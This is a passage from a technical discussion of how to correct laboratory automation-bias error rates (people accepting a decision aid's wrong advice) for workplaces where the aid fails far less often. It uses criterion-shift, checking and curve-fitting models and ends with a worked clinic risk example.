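Shirley and Smidts, in *Bridging the Simulator Gap*, write that people widely acknowledge simulator bias but have not addressed it systematically. SACADA, the NRC's tool for collecting performance data from training simulators, does not account for it. The measured error rate may be too low because people are unusually careful when they expect trouble or know that someone is watching (hypervigilance), or too high because they are careless when nothing real is at stake (cavalier behaviour). In a study of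 simulated anaesthesia that Shirley and Smidts cite, clinicians anticipated a problem in at least 64% of the scenarios.

Shirley and Smidts propose measuring the bias instead of assuming a fixed correction. In a demonstration, they asked 30 student operators how real each session felt and how likely the students had thought various accidents were. They then modelled how the answers related to the time the students took to recognise and diagnose the accident. Researchers who test a decision aid could likewise ask both participants and people who use the aid at work how often they expect it to fail.

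A human reliability method that does well when tested against simulator crews could still be too optimistic in its predictions for a real plant. The International HRA Empirical Study, which the NRC summarised, ran this kind of test, comparing the predictions of several methods with what crews did in simulated scenarios.

### Starting from one experiment

None of the automation-bias experiments described so far corrects its error rates for a workplace where the aid fails less often, and there seems to be no standard formula for this. The recalibration by Epping and colleagues comes closest, but it corrects people's labels for blood cells, not the rate at which they follow an aid's mistakes. It also requires cases from the new setting whose correct labels are known. When the researchers calibrated individuals on images with 50% cancerous cells and applied the result to images with 20%, the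 recalibration hardly changed the error rates.

An analyst therefore has to build a correction from the theory and experiments already described. The methods below all start from the same invented experiment, in which the aid's advice was wrong in 12% of cases and participants accepted 40% of the wrong advice and rejected 5% of the correct advice. These rates give a sensitivity (d') of about 1.90 and a criterion (c) of about 0.70.

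In the workplace of interest, the advice is wrong in 0.1% of cases. If people there still accepted 40% of the wrong advice, they would do so in four cases out of 10,000.

### Moving the criterion

One correction assumes that workers can tell wrong advice from right as well as the participants could, but want more evidence before they reject it. The log odds that a piece of advice is correct, ln[(1 − p)/p], are 1.99 when 12% of advice is wrong and 6.91 when 0.1% is, a difference of 4.91. An ideal observer would raise the criterion by this difference divided by d', or about 2.59. People usually make only a fraction of that shift (k), so

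new c = old c + k × (change in log odds) / d'

and the new error rate is Φ(new c − d'/2).

| k | c | Wrong advice accepted | Correct advice rejected | Accepted errors per 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 40% | 5% | 4.0 |
| 0.25 | 1.34 | 65% | 1.1% | 6.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.99 | 85% | 0.16% | 8.5 |
| 1 | 3.28 | 99% | 0.001% | 9.9 |

The workplace aid is still far safer than the one in the experiment, with which people accepted 480 errors per 10,000 cases. But if k were 0.5, an analyst who applied the experiment's 40% error rate to the workplace would underestimate the remaining risk by about half.

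The calculation requires the failure prevalence in both settings, the rate at which participants rejected correct advice, and k. Many papers report only how often people followed wrong advice, which is not enough to calculate d'.

A single experiment can't determine k either. If participants thought both kinds of mistake equally bad, their optimal criterion was 1.05, and their actual criterion of 0.70 was about two-thirds of the way from neutral to optimal. If they thought accepting wrong advice was twice as bad as rejecting correct advice, the optimum was only 0.68, and they had already reached it. A second group with a different failure prevalence would resolve this. If the aid were wrong in 3% of that group's cases and the group accepted 55% of the wrong advice, k would be about 0.5.

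Without a second group, the analyst has to use a value from other studies. Most of the estimates described earlier lie between 0.09, for drivers who got no feedback after each clip, and 0.79, for people given a cue to the odds. Values from 0.1 to 0.8 give corrected error rates of 50% to 97%.

Knowing what feedback workers get can narrow the range for k. Caruso and colleagues warn that laboratory studies with feedback after every trial may overestimate the effect of rarity in settings where people get little or none. This supports a low k where workers rarely learn whether they were right. A high k may be appropriate if they hear mainly about correct advice they rejected.

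Uncertainty about k matters more here than sampling error. If the 40% came from 100 independent pieces of wrong advice, its 95% confidence interval would be 31% to 50%. With k at 0.5 and d' fixed, the corrected interval would be 79% to 90%, much narrower than the 50% to 97% range produced by uncertainty about k.

The mammogram study by Evans and colleagues allows a rough test of the method, although it concerns rare cancers and not rare aid failures. Radiologists missed 12% of cancers in the laboratory. From that rate, the formula predicts that they would miss 30% in the clinic if k is 0.25 and 54% if k is 0.5. They missed 30% in the clinic. With k at 0.25, the formula also predicts false alarms on 10% of normal cases, but the radiologists raised them on 20%. The match on misses is partly luck, because d' was lower in the clinic.

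The assumption most likely to fail is that d' is the same at work as in the experiment. If workers are worse than the participants at recognising wrong advice, the corrected rate is too low. For instance, with k at 0.25, the error rate would be 72% instead of 65% if d' at work were 1.5 and the criterion still moved to 1.34.

Workers' beliefs about how often the aid fails also matter. If they think 1% of its advice is wrong when the true figure is 0.1%, a k of 0.5 gives an error rate of 67% instead of 85%. However, most published values of k compare people's behaviour with the actual prevalence, so they already include the effect of mistaken beliefs. An analyst who combines one of these values with workers' perceived failure rate would count that effect twice.

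### Correcting people separately

The correction is not linear, so applying it to a group average gives a different answer from applying it to each person and then averaging. Suppose that half of the participants in the invented experiment accepted 10% of the wrong advice and the other half accepted 70%, while everyone rejected 5% of the correct advice. The average is still 40%. With k at 0.5, the first half would accept 33% of wrong advice in the workplace and the second half nearly all of it. The new average is 66%, compared with 85% when the correction is applied to the group average.

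Differences of this size occur in real experiments. Of the 39 students whose commission errors Skitka plotted, 10 followed at most two of the six wrong directives and 18 followed five or six. In the second experiment, 49% of participants made no omission errors, although the average was 1.85 out of six.

Six wrong directives are too few to measure one person's error rate precisely, which makes correcting each person separately unreliable. Some of the students who followed all six would have refused one in a longer test, so part of the spread in measured rates is due to chance. A multilevel model can estimate how much of the spread reflects lasting differences between people, and the analyst can then average the corrected rates over that smaller spread.

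Skitka's data also show how to calculate a correction when a paper doesn't report d'. Students with the aid responded correctly to an average of 83 of the 88 events that the aid announced correctly. If the other five count as rejections of correct advice, the false-alarm rate is 5.6%. With the 65% commission error rate, this gives a d' of 1.19.

For a similar aid that gives a wrong directive 0.1% of the time, the corrected commission rate would be 90% if k is 0.25 and 98% if k is 0.5. These figures are probably too high. Some of the five incorrect responses must have been slips, so the students' true d' was higher than 1.19 and the optimal shift was smaller. The calculation also uses the group average, which overstates the correction when people differ.

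### Counting checks

Workers may skip checks instead of raising their criterion. In that case, the checking model applies, and the error rate is 1 − v × s, where v is the verification rate and s is the chance that a check catches an error. If s is 0.9, someone who checks 80% of wrong outputs accepts 28% of them. If the verification rate falls to 20%, the error rate rises to 82%. The 40% error rate in the invented experiment would correspond to a verification rate of 67%.

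With this method, an employer can measure the verification rate without waiting for the aid to fail. Software can record how often staff open the source behind an AI's answer, whether or not the answer is right. If staff opened the source in 200 of 1,000 logged decisions, the verification rate would be 20%, with a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. That would put the error rate between 80% and 84%. The margin would be wider if most of the decisions came from a few people.

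The value of s has to come from an experiment in which the aid fails, and it may be different at work. Checks can become perfunctory, as they did for some of the students Manzey and colleagues tested, and months of finding nothing could make them more so. If s fell from 0.9 to 0.5, the error rate at a 20% verification rate would rise from 82% to 90%, so assuming a constant s tends to make the estimate too low.

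The opposite error can occur if wrong outputs look suspicious. Staff who check 20% of all outputs might check 50% of the wrong ones, because an odd dose or an unfamiliar name catches their attention. Their error rate would then be 55%, not 82%. An analyst can test for this by comparing how often participants checked wrong and correct outputs.

Applying both corrections in full would be a mistake. Skipped checks can look like a higher criterion, so values of k from experiments where people could stop searching early may already reflect some skipped checks. If a workplace has good logs, the analyst should use their verification rate and change s only with separate evidence that people have become more reluctant to overrule the aid.

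### Fitting a curve to several prevalences

A researcher can avoid choosing between the two explanations by testing several failure prevalences and fitting a curve. One suitable equation is

ln[E / (1 − E)] = a + b × ln[p / (1 − p)]

where E is the conditional error rate and p is the failure prevalence. The log odds keep the predicted error rate between 0 and 100%. A negative b means that people make more errors when failures are rarer.

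Suppose the researcher extends the invented experiment to four groups, with these results:

| Advice that is wrong | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|
| 24% | 32% |
| 12% | 40% |
| 6% | 48% |
| 3% | 55% |

The fitted slope, b, is −0.41, so the odds of an error multiply by about 2.6 every time the odds of a failure fall tenfold. At a failure prevalence of 0.1%, the curve predicts an error rate of 84%. The criterion method gives almost the same rate, 85%, because a k of 0.5 would produce roughly these four results.

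A straight line through the raw percentages would also fit the four groups fairly well, but it predicts an error rate of only 55% at a failure rate of 0.1%. On that scale, 3% and 0.1% are close together, although failures are 30 times rarer at 0.1%. The slope that Caruso and colleagues fitted to visual-search studies has the same limitation. Each of their comparisons also compared a medium prevalence of 40% to 60% with one at least 25 percentage points away, so none resembles a fall from 12% to 0.1%.

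The prediction is a large extrapolation even on the log-odds scale, where the distance from 3% to 0.1% is one and a half times the distance between the highest and lowest prevalences tested. If each group gave 100 independent responses to wrong advice, the 95% confidence interval for the prediction would be about 63% to 94%.

A fifth group with wrong advice in 0.5% of cases would narrow the interval to roughly 75% to 90%. But collecting 100 responses to wrong advice in that group would take 20,000 decisions, compared with 6,250 for the other four groups combined.

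These intervals assume that the curve keeps its shape below the tested range, which is the assumption most likely to fail. If all four groups had accepted 40% of the wrong advice, the regression would predict 40% for the workplace too. But if checking stops being worthwhile once fewer than 0.42% of outputs are wrong, as in the earlier example of a two-minute check, people might accept almost all wrong advice when only 0.1% of outputs are wrong. Collecting more data at prevalences above 3% would not reveal that threshold.

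The curve could also predict too many errors. If a rule or the software forces staff to check every output, their verification rate can't fall much, and the error rate may level off. A researcher who expects a threshold or a plateau should use the available trials to test the lowest feasible prevalence, even if that leaves fewer points on the curve.

### How wrong can the measured rate be?

An error rate can't exceed 100%, so a measured rate of 40% can be too low by a factor of at most 2.5, and a measured rate of 5% by a factor of at most 20.

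A low error rate from an experiment with frequent failures therefore deserves the most suspicion. Suppose that participants accepted 5% of wrong advice and rejected 5% of correct advice, which gives a d' of 3.29. Lowering the failure rate from 12% to 0.1% would raise their acceptance of wrong advice to 18% with k at 0.5 and to 44% with k at 1. The 2.1% error rate in Kunar and colleagues' mammogram experiment could have been too low by a factor of up to 48, and it was ten times higher when cancers were rare.

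The same limit makes it risky to borrow a multiplier from another study. Multiplying the 40% by the factor of ten from the mammogram experiment would give an impossible 400%. An analyst can instead transfer the change in z, which was 1.20 for the cancers that the aid failed to box. Adding 1.20 to z(0.40) and converting back gives an error rate of 83%. This is only a rough check, because the mammogram experiment changed the odds of a target 49-fold, while lowering the failure rate from 12% to 0.1% changes the odds of a failure 136-fold.

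In a risk calculation, the share of all cases in which people accept wrong advice can't exceed the failure prevalence. If 0.1% of advice is wrong, people can accept wrong advice in at most ten of every 10,000 cases. Calculating this upper bound requires only a sound estimate of how often the aid fails, not a model of behaviour or an experiment.

The estimate of failure prevalence may be the weakest part of the calculation. If a hospital audits 3,000 pieces of advice and finds three wrong, the 95% confidence interval for the prevalence runs from 0.02% to 0.29%. The upper figure is 14 times the lower one, whereas an error rate of 100% is only 2.5 times one of 40%. The hospital would therefore learn more by auditing more advice than by refining its 40% error-rate estimate. The audit also needs to include advice that nobody questioned, or it will undercount the failures and make the upper bound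 too low.

The understatement can exceed a factor of 2.5 if the analyst multiplies the error rate by itself. Suppose two people check the aid independently and an error gets through only if both accept it. The chance of this is 16% (40% times 40%) at the laboratory rate and 72% at the corrected rate of 85%. The limit on the understatement rises to a factor of 6.25. However, people who share the same experience of a dependable aid are unlikely to err independently.

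A majority vote can be less accurate than one person's judgment. Epping and colleagues point out that if each person is right with probability p, a majority of three is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which is less than p when p is below one half. If each person accepts 40% of wrong advice, a majority of three accepts 35%, but if each accepts 85%, the majority accepts 94%. A risk analysis based on a laboratory rate of 40% would therefore count the vote as a safeguard, even though it would increase errors if the actual rate were 85%.

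### When the measured rate is too high

An enriched trial can make some failures rarer than they are in practice and others more common. With the screening aid described earlier, 31% of alerts are wrong in an enriched trial, compared with 96% at a realistic cancer prevalence. When the aid gives no alert, it is wrong 2.7% of the time in the enriched trial and about 0.06% of the time at the realistic prevalence.

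Suppose readers in the trial err on 40% of each kind of failure, again with a d' of 1.90, and that k is 0.5. The correction raises the omission rate to 78%. It lowers the commission rate to 10%, because most alerts in real screening are false. An analyst who used one overall failure prevalence to correct both error rates would get at least one of them badly wrong.

The correction for commission errors also implies that readers will dismiss more of the correct alerts. The conditional error rate does not include these dismissals, so a risk analysis should count them separately.

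Feedback can also reverse the direction of the correction. Caruso and colleagues describe a mammogram experiment in which Kunar and others gave volunteers exaggerated feedback about misses after each block of trials. The volunteers became too ready to report a cancer, even though cancers were rare. In the invented experiment, a k of −0.1 would lower the error rate from 40% to 30%. A workplace that investigates every accepted error and ignores unnecessary rejections might create similar conditions.

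Differences in workload and case mix can outweigh differences in prevalence. An analyst should adjust for case mix before correcting for prevalence, because the prevalence correction starts from the measured rate.

Students may also care less than professionals about the outcome. If the 40% came from careless participants, the true rate for conscientious workers could be below 40% even after an upward correction for rarity, so the laboratory rate is not a safe lower limit. For omissions, a more defensible lower limit is the error rate of people who do the same work without an aid, which was 3% in Skitka's first experiment. Even this may be too low if targets were more common in the experiment than in the workplace, because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare (the low-prevalence effect).

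### Reporting a corrected rate

An analyst rarely knows k, the verification rate and the effect of the laboratory well enough to defend a single corrected figure. Greco, Podofillini and Dang note that human error probabilities vary even between situations that analysts put in the same category, for example because the data come from different scenarios and plants. A range is therefore more honest, and the following steps produce one.

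1. State how often the aid failed in the experiment and how often it fails in the workplace, with separate figures for silences and for alerts or advice. Give the target prevalence in both settings as well. If anyone asked participants or workers how often they thought the aid failed, include their answers.
2. Report the raw counts behind the measured error rate, the rate at which people rejected correct output, and the feedback they received. Show the error rate on each person's first failure separately if the data allow it.
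3. Adjust for differences in the mix of cases.
4. Choose a correction to suit the data. Use the checking model if the workplace has reliable logs, a fitted curve if the experiment tested several prevalences, and the criterion model if it tested only one. If the paper reports only how often people followed wrong advice, use the upper bound.
5. Give a low, a middle and a high value, and say which assumption produces each.
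6. Put all three values and the upper bound through the risk calculation, and see whether the decision changes.

For the invented experiment, the statement could read: "Participants accepted 40% of wrong advice when 12% of advice was wrong. In our clinic, about 0.1% of advice is wrong. We estimate that staff will accept 85% of that wrong advice, with a plausible range of 50% to 97%, assuming they recognise wrong advice as well as the participants did."

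Suppose the clinic uses the aid for 50,000 cases a year, so about 50 pieces of advice are wrong, and its managers will tolerate at most 30 of those being accepted.

| Assumption | Wrong advice accepted | Accepted errors per year |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory rate holds | 40% | 20 |
| k = 0.1 | 50% | 25 |
| k = 0.25 | 65% | 33 |
| Staff check 20% of wrong advice, s = 0.9 | 82% | 41 |
| k = 0.5 | 85% | 43 |
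| k = 0.8 | 97% | 48 |
| Staff catch nothing | 100% | 50 |

The aid passes with the laboratory rate and fails under most of the corrections. The limit of 30 corresponds to an error rate of 60%, which people would reach with a k of about 0.2. The aid would fail whether the true rate is 85% or 97%, so the managers only need to know whether staff adjust to rare failures by more than a fifth of the optimal amount. Most of the evidence suggests that they do.

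The correction might not matter if the managers set a different limit. With a limit of 60 accepted errors a year, the aid would pass even if staff caught nothing, and with a limit of 15 it would fail even at the laboratory rate. If the limit falls in between, the clinic can log how often staff check the aid, plant old cases with known errors, or assume the upper bound and add a safeguard that doesn't depend on people noticing the aid's mistakes.
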